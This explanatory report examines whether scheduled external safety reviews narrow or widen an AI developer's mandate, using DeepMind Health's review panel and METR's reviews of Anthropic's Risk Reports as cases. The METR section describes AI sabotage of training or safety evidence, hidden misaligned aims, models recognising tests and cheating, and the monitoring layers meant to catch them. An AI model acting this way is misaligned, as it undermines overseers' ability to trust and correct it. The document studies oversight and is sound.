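# Whether scheduled external reviews of an AI developer's safety performance constrain or expand its mandate

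## What a scheduled external review is and how it can change an AI developer's mandate

In an external review, people outside an AI developer assess how safely it builds, tests and runs its systems. A scheduled review happens at set intervals, such as every six months or every two years, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Funders, regulators and oversight bodies order such reviews, and sometimes developers do too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that in September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and the same document signalled no government regulation for now.

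*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders catch safety problems that a company overlooks or has commercial reasons to play down, and that credible audits let customers, insurers and investors commit to AI with more confidence. Finding problems may lead a developer to do less, or to do it later, while greater confidence from these groups may lead it to do more. Whether a given review constrains or expands the developer's mandate depends more on what the developer could already do before the review than on how strict the reviewers are.

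### Mandate, commissioner, default and trigger

An AI developer's mandate is what it may train, use internally, release, and sell in each market. Law, permits, funding conditions and the developer's own policies all set limits, and one part of the mandate can change without the others. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a set of proposals from 2023, distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. It suggests considering a development licence because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies often use models internally well before the public sees them.

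The commissioner is whoever orders the review. A house buyer usually orders the survey, and most buyers would be more suspicious of one ordered by the seller.

The default is what the developer may do if no review takes place or if the reviewers reach no conclusion. For example, a restaurant may stay open if the hygiene inspector has not yet visited.

A trigger is a written rule that a given finding must lead to a given change in the mandate. Britain has one for new drivers that applies without debate about the individual case. According to the government's guidance page *Penalty points (endorsements)*, a driver who gets six or more points within two years of passing the test loses the licence.

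### Reviews, tests and investigations

Most outside scrutiny of AI so far has dealt with single models. Testers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. According to NPR, if the system turns out to be very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the general public; if it lies or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. The test informs a decision that someone already has to make about one product.

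A scheduled review examines the company, including who decides on releases, how it secures its models, and what staff do when a safeguard fails. Brundage and colleagues defend this wider scope on the ground that risk arises from software, hardware and management together, and that a model can do harm even if it never leaves the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own published safety policy, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the policy is good enough. A developer can easily pass a compliance review if its policy demands little.

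An investigation after an incident also differs from a scheduled review, because the incident determines when the investigation happens and what it covers. Investigators try to find out what failed, whereas scheduled reviewers may find no failure at all.

Brundage and colleagues recommend annual or half-yearly assessment for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews for new training runs, releases and incidents, and continuous automated monitoring for anything that changes daily. They warn that a conclusion about a fast-changing system can mislead within days or weeks. A scheduled review also may not coincide with any decision, so it may not affect the developer's mandate unless someone has written down beforehand what a finding will change.

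### Monitoring and authorisation

A review can change a developer's mandate in two ways. In monitoring, the developer is already free to act, and a bad finding removes some of that freedom. In authorisation, a rule bars the developer from doing something until it gets a good finding. A new driver can face both. Reaching six penalty points costs them their licence, which is monitoring. To get it back, they must apply for a provisional licence and pass the theory and practical tests again, which is authorisation.

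*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares two ways of regulating a firm whose product may turn out good or bad for society. The firm earns the same either way, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw. Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the product is good. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority orders the product off the market when *q* falls to a threshold *z*. Under authorisation, the authority also sets a higher threshold *S*, which *q* must reach before the product goes on sale. When *q* is between *z* and *S*, the product keeps its current status, so it stays on sale if it is already being sold and stays off the market if it is still awaiting approval.

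Withdrawal is also less useful when a decision is hard to reverse. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clear only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. Some AI decisions are like this. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it has published for anyone to copy.

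Proposals to require AI developers to get authorisation go back several years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites this testimony in its own plan for such a regime. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) names three points at which a government could withhold approval: training, the release of weights, and access through a programming interface. The European Union's AI Act, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes it, requires both assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market and monitoring afterwards.

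The default also affects who looks for evidence. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can act only once a product is on the market and can impose a fine only with proof of harm. If the regulator leaves the product on sale while its harm is unknown, the firm has no reason to investigate, because proof can only lead to a fine. If the regulator bans products of unknown harm, the firm may investigate to escape the ban, provided the fine would not take all its profit. The result applies only loosely to AI, because the model covers products that a firm cannot easily modify once it knows the harm, and developers modify AI systems all the time. Still, it gives a reason to expect a developer to be more candid when it needs a finding to proceed than when a finding can only count against it.

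### The net effect

A simple yardstick puts both routes on one scale. Let scope stand for how much the developer may do. Then:

net effect = (chance of a pass × scope after a pass) + (chance of a fail × scope after a fail) − scope without any review

The numbers in this example are pure invention, on a scale where 100 means complete freedom.

| | Developer needs permission | Developer is free unless a review goes badly |
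|---|---|---|
| Scope without any review | 20 | 100 |
| Scope after a pass | 60 | 100 |
| Scope after a fail | 20 | 70 |
| Chance of a pass | 80% | 80% |
| Expected scope with the review | 52 | 94 |
| Net effect | +32 | −6 |

In the permission column, the sum is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, which is 32 more than the 20 the developer would otherwise have. In the other column, it is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, which is 6 less than the 100 it would otherwise have. The review therefore expands the mandate in the first case and narrows it in the second, even though the same reviewers pass the same share of developers in both.

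Tougher reviewers would not turn the first developer's average gain into a loss or the second's average loss into a gain. If they passed only one developer in ten, the first would still gain 4 on average, because a fail leaves its scope unchanged, while the second would lose 27, because it has nothing to gain from a pass. The pass rate determines whether a developer gains or loses on average only when a review can both expand and reduce its scope. For example, a developer whose scope is 50 by default, 80 after a pass and 20 after a fail gains on average if its chance of passing is better than even. An inconclusive review returns the developer to its default scope, neither expanding nor reducing it.

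The gain of 32 measures the effect of the review alone, not of the permit rule behind it. Without that rule, the first developer might have had a scope of 100, and compared with that, an expected 52 is a heavy loss. Someone who says that a safety review "let" a company expand and someone who says that regulation held it back may therefore both be right, because they are using different baselines. Scope also has no natural unit. Nobody knows how to add the right to train a larger model to the right to sell an existing one to hospitals, so for a real developer one can usually hope to establish only whether the effect is positive or negative and roughly how large it is.

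Two other distinct outcomes produce no net change in the mandate. In one, the review changes documents or safeguards but not scope. Testing before release can have a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. The mandate stayed the same, but the product was presumably safer.

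A review can also leave the developer's mandate unchanged. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may adopt audits for the legitimacy they confer, and that auditor and client can share an interest in looking rigorous. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) says that AI audits "produce reports, not licenses". A developer may also keep the final say. Under Anthropic's safety policy, for example, the chief executive and a designated safety officer ordinarily make the final decision on deployment, regardless of what outside reviewers have written.

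### Why the comparison is hard to make

Once a review has taken place, nobody can observe the last term of the formula, scope without any review. What the developer was doing beforehand is an imperfect baseline, because scope can change over time even without a review.

A developer's mandate changes partly because people prepare for the review, which can narrow what the developer does before anyone finds anything wrong. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees improved their performance when they expected an audit. They also warn of "review-time behavior", where staff change their habits around the expected date and then change them back. A developer that drops a risky plan in the spring because reviewers are due in the summer will get a clean report that doesn't show the review's effect. Henry and colleagues find something similar in their model: when information is easy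 to gather, a firm that faces possible withdrawal delays its own launch to postpone that withdrawal.

AI developers that choose when they are reviewed can wait until their safety performance looks good. A fixed schedule removes some of that freedom, but developers can still influence the review's scope and publication.

Other events in the same months could also explain a change in a developer's mandate. NPR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or unexpectedly. If either company later restricts a model, the reason could be the incidents, the evaluators, a rival's conduct or fear of legislation. A voluntary review might even help prevent legislation, in which case the developer's scope would have shrunk without the review. The most convincing evidence of a review's effect is a trigger that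 someone invoked or a decision whose published reasons cite the review's finding, and a change that merely follows a review is much weaker evidence.

### Six questions to ask of any review

- Who commissions it? A funder can withhold money and a regulator can withhold a permit. A developer that orders its own review can usually ignore it.
- Who pays? Brundage and colleagues put the lightest audits they recommend at very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level at $1 million or more. For the most demanding levels they want the money to come from someone other than the developer.
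- What access do the reviewers get? Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company means to govern itself; staff interviews, internal messages and system logs are better evidence of what it does. When OpenAI announced outside assessors in November 2026, one critic complained that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
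- What can the public read? The possibilities run from nothing at all to a detailed report with the developer's planned follow-up.
- What does a finding trigger? Homewood and colleagues set out three possible answers for a company that fails a review: delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas.
- What changed afterwards? A new permit counts as a change in the mandate, and so does a cancelled model. A new paragraph in a policy counts only if it alters what the developer may do.

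## DeepMind Health's independent reviewers, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind Health was the medical arm of DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014. Its first product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital clinicians when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. The alerts came from a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula. The app contained no AI, but DeepMind hoped to add it later.

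The work began in July 2015, after doctors at the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, approached the company. The trust signed an agreement on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, not with DeepMind itself, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. That October and November, the trust handed over five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test the app, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017).

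*New Scientist* criticised the deal in April 2016. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation in May. A letter to the trust from Caldicott (2016), who advised on the use of patient data as National Data Guardian, shows that the ICO had been in touch by 12 May.

### The panel and its terms

According to the panel's reports, DeepMind announced the panel together with its health unit in February 2016. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) claim that the company invited nine reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The Science Media Centre, which briefs journalists, dates the invitations to June 2016, which would be after both the *New Scientist* article and the ICO's first contact. DeepMind may have announced the panel first and filled it later, but then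 their claim is wrong. DeepMind had received the patient records before either date.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose the reviewers, though none had worked with him before. They included a venture capitalist, Eileen Burbidge, and a former member of Parliament, Julian Huppert, whom the others elected chair. The reviewers served one-year terms without pay. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and raised the sum when they spent £59,315 in the first year.

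On paper, the reviewers had wide freedom. They signed no non-disclosure agreement, could speak to the press whenever they liked, and could hire anyone without DeepMind's approval. They saw unredacted contracts and described their access as "almost unfettered". Their only obligation was to publish a report each year.

The reviewers had no power over DeepMind's mandate, the range of things it may do. No written rule tied any restriction to their findings. The company could sign up another hospital whatever they thought, as long as it kept to the law and its contracts.

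### The first report and the regulator's ruling

The reviewers' first report came out on 5 July 2017, the same day as *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017). The reviewers admitted that they could not assess the technology themselves, so they invited three security companies to bid and hired First Base Technologies. Over two weeks, its analysts examined the app, its connections to other systems, the servers and the data centre. They found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium. They examined only systems that DeepMind controlled, so their favourable findings did not cover the Royal Free's own computers.

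The panel also chose four experts, on the advice of the medical royal colleges, to review the medical value of DeepMind's projects. A kidney specialist reviewed Streams, and the other three reviewed DeepMind's research on eye scans and radiotherapy planning. All four were positive about the technology's potential, but the panel saw a common theme in their reviews, that DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new approach. Hu-Tech, an ergonomics consultancy, examined Streams and noted, among other things, that clinicians could not use the screen while wearing surgical gloves.

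The panel also commissioned a legal opinion from Mills & Reeve. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides what happens to personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's instructions. The firm concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. The panel inferred that any legal problem with the test data was a matter for the Royal Free, and declined to comment further.

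The ICO had ruled two days earlier, on 3 July. (The dated announcements show this gap, though the panel's second report puts it at one day.) The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), which announced the ruling, says the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act and had not told patients enough about the test. Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017) adds that the trust had breached four data protection principles and that the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found the number of records excessive.

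The two verdicts are legally compatible, since Denham also treated DeepMind as a processor. But they leave very different impressions, because the panel examined only DeepMind's side of the deal and the breach was on the Royal Free's. According to *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), by the campaign group medConfidential, the National Data Guardian had already said in February 2017 that the transfer had an "inappropriate legal basis". The group also mocked the panel's report, comparing it to an alibi from DeepMind's mother.

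In their report, the reviewers wanted DeepMind to meet a higher standard than other companies because of its tie to Google, and criticised it for doing too little to address public fears that Google would get the data. They also complained that DeepMind's 2015 agreement with the trust lacked clarity, though the two had replaced it by then. But Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers seemed unsure how the company applied AI to health data, which suggests that wide access had not let them fully understand the work.

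### Who brought about each change

The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000. Instead it asked the trust to sign an undertaking to establish a legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in them, assess the effects on privacy, and commission an audit. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the undertaking allowed Streams to keep using the data in the meantime.

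DeepMind accepted most of the panel's recommendations. In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health replied point by point and promised to publish all future NHS contracts and address every weakness First Base had found. It was less receptive to the panel's worry that hospitals might use Streams data to monitor staff, answering that hospital software already recorded the times of staff actions.

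| Change | When | What brought it about |
|---|---|---|
| New contract replaces the 2015 data agreement | 10 November 2016 | Press criticism, with the ICO already investigating |
| DeepMind publishes its NHS contracts | Under way before July 2017 | DeepMind's own policy; the panel asked it to make the policy firm |
| Work on security weaknesses | 2017–2018 | The panel's audit |
| Streams warns of a lost signal and gives clearer choices for answering an alert | By June 2018 | The panel's ergonomics reviews |
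| More work with patients and the public | From September 2016, expanded in 2017–2018 | DeepMind began it; the panel pressed for more, and the ICO's ruling added pressure |
| Legal basis, privacy assessment and audit at the Royal Free | 2017–2019 | The ICO |
| Amendment to the Royal Free contract and end of an old memorandum | Agreed by June 2018 | The audit that the ICO required |

The new contract is the change most easily misattributed to the panel. The agreements enclosed with a letter from Powis (2016), the Royal Free's medical director, are dated 10 November 2016, almost eight months before the panel published anything. The reviewers may have argued for a new contract in private, but in their own report they attribute it to the press criticism.

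The event in the last row was less dramatic than it looks. The January 2016 memorandum described services that DeepMind then planned to develop with the trust. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) reports an agreement to end the memorandum because it was no longer relevant. The contract amendment would require DeepMind to warn the trust if it thought an instruction broke data protection law.

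The panel's changes made Streams safer or easier to use and left DeepMind free to do everything it had done before. The ICO came closer to restricting the mandate by requiring the trust to have a proper legal basis before testing anything else on its patients' records.

### The second report and the question of the owner

For its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote 12 principles for health technology companies. The principles went beyond legal duties, covering matters such as reasonable profit and avoiding monopoly. DeepMind agreed that the panel could judge it against them every year.

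The reviewers still could not say how DeepMind Health would make money. They worried that hospitals might become dependent on its software, though they welcomed its use of open standards. They also questioned a promise on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", because its breast-screening research was going to use Google's cloud.

The panel then asked whether Alphabet, the parent of both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could drop the promises. It recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make even its non-binding commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

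The second report was less demanding about security than the first. In 2017 the panel had especially backed First Base's advice to keep testing regularly. A year later it saw no need for another audit and wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the weaknesses. But in its response, printed just above that sentence, DeepMind described several of the fixes as planned and one as waiting on changes to third-party software.

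The panel's terms also changed. The reviewers had asked for pay, because unpaid work favoured people whose employers could spare them, and for a less improvised way of choosing members. DeepMind paid each of them £6,157 a year, the standard rate for an NHS non-executive director. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI, the post Suleyman had held in 2017, would have the final say. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. These changes gave DeepMind more influence over the panel's membership and time to prepare a response to its findings, but no veto over them.

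DeepMind replied on 15 June. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would make the legal terms of its NHS partnerships clearer. He did not mention any way to bind Alphabet.

### Google takes over

On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data, and did not mention the independent review panel. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent review panel*, a company spokesperson called the panel "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and thought it unlikely to suit a global effort. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind had confirmed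 the panel would not continue in its existing form.

Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* story of April 2019, reported that Google had discussed restructuring the panel before deciding to disband it. Members had reportedly questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. DeepMind confirmed on 18 September 2019 that the health team had moved.

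In June the panel worried about whether voluntary commitments could survive a decision by the owner. The panel was itself one of those commitments, and by November such a decision had ended it.

The ICO's requirements lasted longer because they applied to the Royal Free, which had not changed owner. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the trust had completed all the required actions. The ICO also told every hospital using Streams to have the right legal documents in place before the service moved to Google. By July 2019 the ICO was satisfied that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe, a much more favourable view than Denham's in 2017.

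### A check, or reassurance?

The case that the panel was a real check rests on its freedom to publish and on the faults DeepMind corrected. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to copy the panel.

But the panel did not slow the spread of Streams, even where its own findings gave it a reason to try. In 2017 it said the move to other hospitals needed more thought. In its June 2018 report, it was still waiting for a full evaluation of whether the app worked, and would not comment formally on the app's clinical value without one. In the same report, the panel listed Imperial College Healthcare, Yeovil, and Taunton and Somerset as trusts due to start using Streams that year, but did not ask DeepMind to wait. A rule making each new hospital's adoption conditional on the evaluation would have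 let the panel's doubts limit DeepMind's mandate.

Alternatively, the panel may have helped Streams spread by making DeepMind look trustworthy. Suleyman and King used it that way when the ICO ruled against the Royal Free, listing the reviewers among the improvements DeepMind had made. DeepMind went from one hospital trust contracted for Streams to four while the panel existed.

The panel's findings probably explain little of that growth. When DeepMind responded to the first report in July 2017, it had already published contracts with the Royal Free, Imperial, and Taunton and Somerset, so only Yeovil could have signed because of the report. The panel's existence may have reassured the others, but neither DeepMind's statements nor the panel's reports name a hospital that signed because of it. Hospitals had a simpler reason to want Streams, since nurses at the Royal Free said it saved them up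 to two hours a day. Digital Health observed that even the ICO's investigation had not stopped DeepMind from signing up other trusts.

The panel therefore probably had almost no net effect on the mandate, though it may have expanded it slightly, by an amount nobody can measure. The work did not end with the panel either. Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google* (2019) reported that Google would continue working with three of the four trusts, all except Yeovil.

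## METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

DeepMind could end its health panel at will because only the company's own promise kept the panel in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written outside review into a public policy, with set intervals and rules for choosing reviewers. This Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. Under it, Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, and outsiders review some of these reports.

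METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and October 2026. The first two covered reports that Anthropic wrote before the current system existed.

### From draft to outside review

The current procedure comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model that poses much greater risks of misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It goes through these steps:

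1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods in the draft. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, approve the report. They also decide what the company will go on to develop and release.
4. The two executives send the report and their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body within Anthropic's governance.
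5. If there is to be a formal outside review, Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It may black out only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
6. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

The executives therefore decide before the formal outside review begins. They see any outside comments that have already arrived, but they need not wait for more. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

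The board and the Trust normally receive the decision but do not need to approve it. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic does not wait for the next Risk Report to release a model either. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. If it uses a riskier model only internally, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis.

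External reviewers need experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and must know how such tests can mislead. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. Neither the organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The same personal restrictions apply to their managers. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer, and the Trust must approve it.

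A reviewer says whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any of its main claims and why, and what would reduce the risks further. The reviewer also judges whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it cut from the public version. The reviewer is not asked whether Anthropic should keep training or selling the models, but could recommend stopping as a way to reduce risk.

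Reviewers are not allowed to reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost. Otherwise they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a compliance review from a third party, which covers the policy's main procedures but not results.

### When Anthropic has to allow a review

Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment and a practice it will "work toward". A full review is required only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions.

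A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The company can therefore publish a reasonably complete report on an extremely capable model, or a mostly blacked-out report on a weaker one, without having anyone review it.

This has some logic, because if the public can read the evidence, any expert can criticise it, and an appointed reviewer adds less. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the cuts are significant.

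The Trust can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange it. This is the only route to a review that does not depend on Anthropic's executives, though the policy allows such a review to stay private.

The external review requirement probably did not apply to METR's first three reviews. The first two either predate the requirement or cover reports that predate it. The third covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had determined that this model had not reached even the lower threshold for automated research in the previous version of the policy.

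### How the rules moved

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. Under it, the company had to test its models at least every three months and promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late, according to its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026). The extra time had let staff get better performance from the models, which matters because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of testing to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

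Anthropic doubled the time allowed after a deadline was missed by three days. The delay was trivial, and rushed tests may well be worse. A regulator might also have doubled the time, but a developer would have had to persuade it first.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed far more. Anthropic dropped its promises to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, and to stop on its own if it lacked the safeguards. The same version introduced Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

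Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. That delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every rival with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. A later update added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, which it could already do.

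The Trust gained the power to request reviews and approve reviewers on 29 April 2026. METR published its third review nine days later, so Anthropic had probably engaged METR before the Trust had these powers.

Version 3.4 then increased scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, when it cuts something from a public Risk Report. But it also reduced scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to share the complete text with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

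In the same version, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. The threshold no longer counts as crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. This threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory, so the revision makes compulsory review less likely.

### The pilot and the Opus 4.6 report

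METR's first two reviews dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful action by an AI model against the people who rely on it. A model that does much of a developer's work could, for example, interfere with the training of later models or with evidence about their safety.

Anthropic wrote a trial report on sabotage risk in 2025 to practice for requirements that its policy might later impose. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated the risk from two models already in use, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as very low but not negligible. METR saw drafts of both the full report and the public version, so it could compare them. During the process, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review.

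Anthropic also argued that the assessment would hold for future models within a stated scope. Such a report could expand a developer's mandate a little, because a company that has already defended a class of models needs less argument to release the next one. But no rule required Anthropic to get METR's approval before relying on the report in this way.

The second report followed from a promise Anthropic made when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model. Anthropic's policy at the time required a detailed case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The promised reports were meant to make less depend on that judgement.

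METR (2026) published its response on 12 March. It reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report and explained how its two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the content of the March version, and promised a further review if the final text differed in any way that affected its opinions. This made it harder for Anthropic to get a review of one text and then publish another.

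METR used other evidence as well as the report. In its review of the March version, METR (2026) lists evidence it had gathered independently, including its measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete and early results from several unpublished tests. It had done this work for other purposes, but the results informed its view of the model's abilities and of how readily recent Claude models cheat. Anthropic also provided non-public evidence, including five passages it had kept out of the public report.

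The clearest result of this exchange was a new version of the report. A revised report can matter because it gives staff and outsiders a better account of the risk. But the revision did not change what Anthropic could do with Opus 4.6, which was already in use when METR began its review.

### METR rejects an argument

In the section on automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The worry is that a model able to do the work of a large research team might produce new weapons, or much more powerful AI, faster than anyone could prepare for them.

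METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, though METR agreed with the claim on other grounds. METR had seen non-public material for the review and still had some from an earlier one.

METR again produced an original and an updated review. When it published both on 8 May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. The planned revisions did not satisfy METR, which still judged in the updated review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

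This is the best test so far of what happens under the policy after a bad finding. Anthropic's reviewer publicly rejected its argument. That was embarrassing for Anthropic, but it did not have to withdraw the report, restrict Opus 4.6 or hold back the next model.

A rule that automatically triggered restrictions would have been hard to design for this case. Anthropic would have had to limit a model that METR itself considered low-risk if an inadequate argument were enough to trigger them, but METR's criticism would have had no effect if they required a finding of high risk. A rule could give the developer a fixed period to produce an adequate argument and restrict new releases if it didn't, but the policy contains no such rule.

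Anthropic recommends something closer to it for the industry as a whole. In the RSP it writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. METR did the second of these jobs in May, but with no power to enforce its answer. (Anthropic's recommendation applies to models past certain thresholds of capability or use, and by its own account Opus 4.6 had not reached the one for automated research.)

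### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report's coverage had to be complete up to 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap the policy allows.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. METR's review of this section of the Risk Report came out more than two months later, so it cannot have caused either the higher rating or the decision on Model 2. METR's earlier reviews may have led Anthropic to rate the risk more cautiously, but neither organisation has said so.

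In the section of its *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret and very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affect everything they do. It accepts that a model might behave badly only in particular situations, but expects little harm from this. It also argues that monitoring, restricted access and code reviews would probably stop most of the remaining harm.

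Anthropic is less confident in some layers than in others. It thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has hidden aims that affect all its behaviour. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such aims exist. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. It also lists reasons for doubt, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The section includes a review by Claude, but this does not replace an independent review.

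In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess whether the argument was coherent, but could not check the company's logs to see whether its monitoring worked as described.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing. Its feedback before publication led METR to make only small changes to wording and method, and none to its conclusions.

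Even an unused veto may lead reviewers to write more gently, and the public cannot tell how many reviews a company has blocked. The veto is also in tension with the RSP, which allows a reviewer to publish anything that is not confidential. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future. Five days before their review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

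The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised METR's verdict in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low." If he is right, METR had again accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising its methodology. In November, METR's fifth review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

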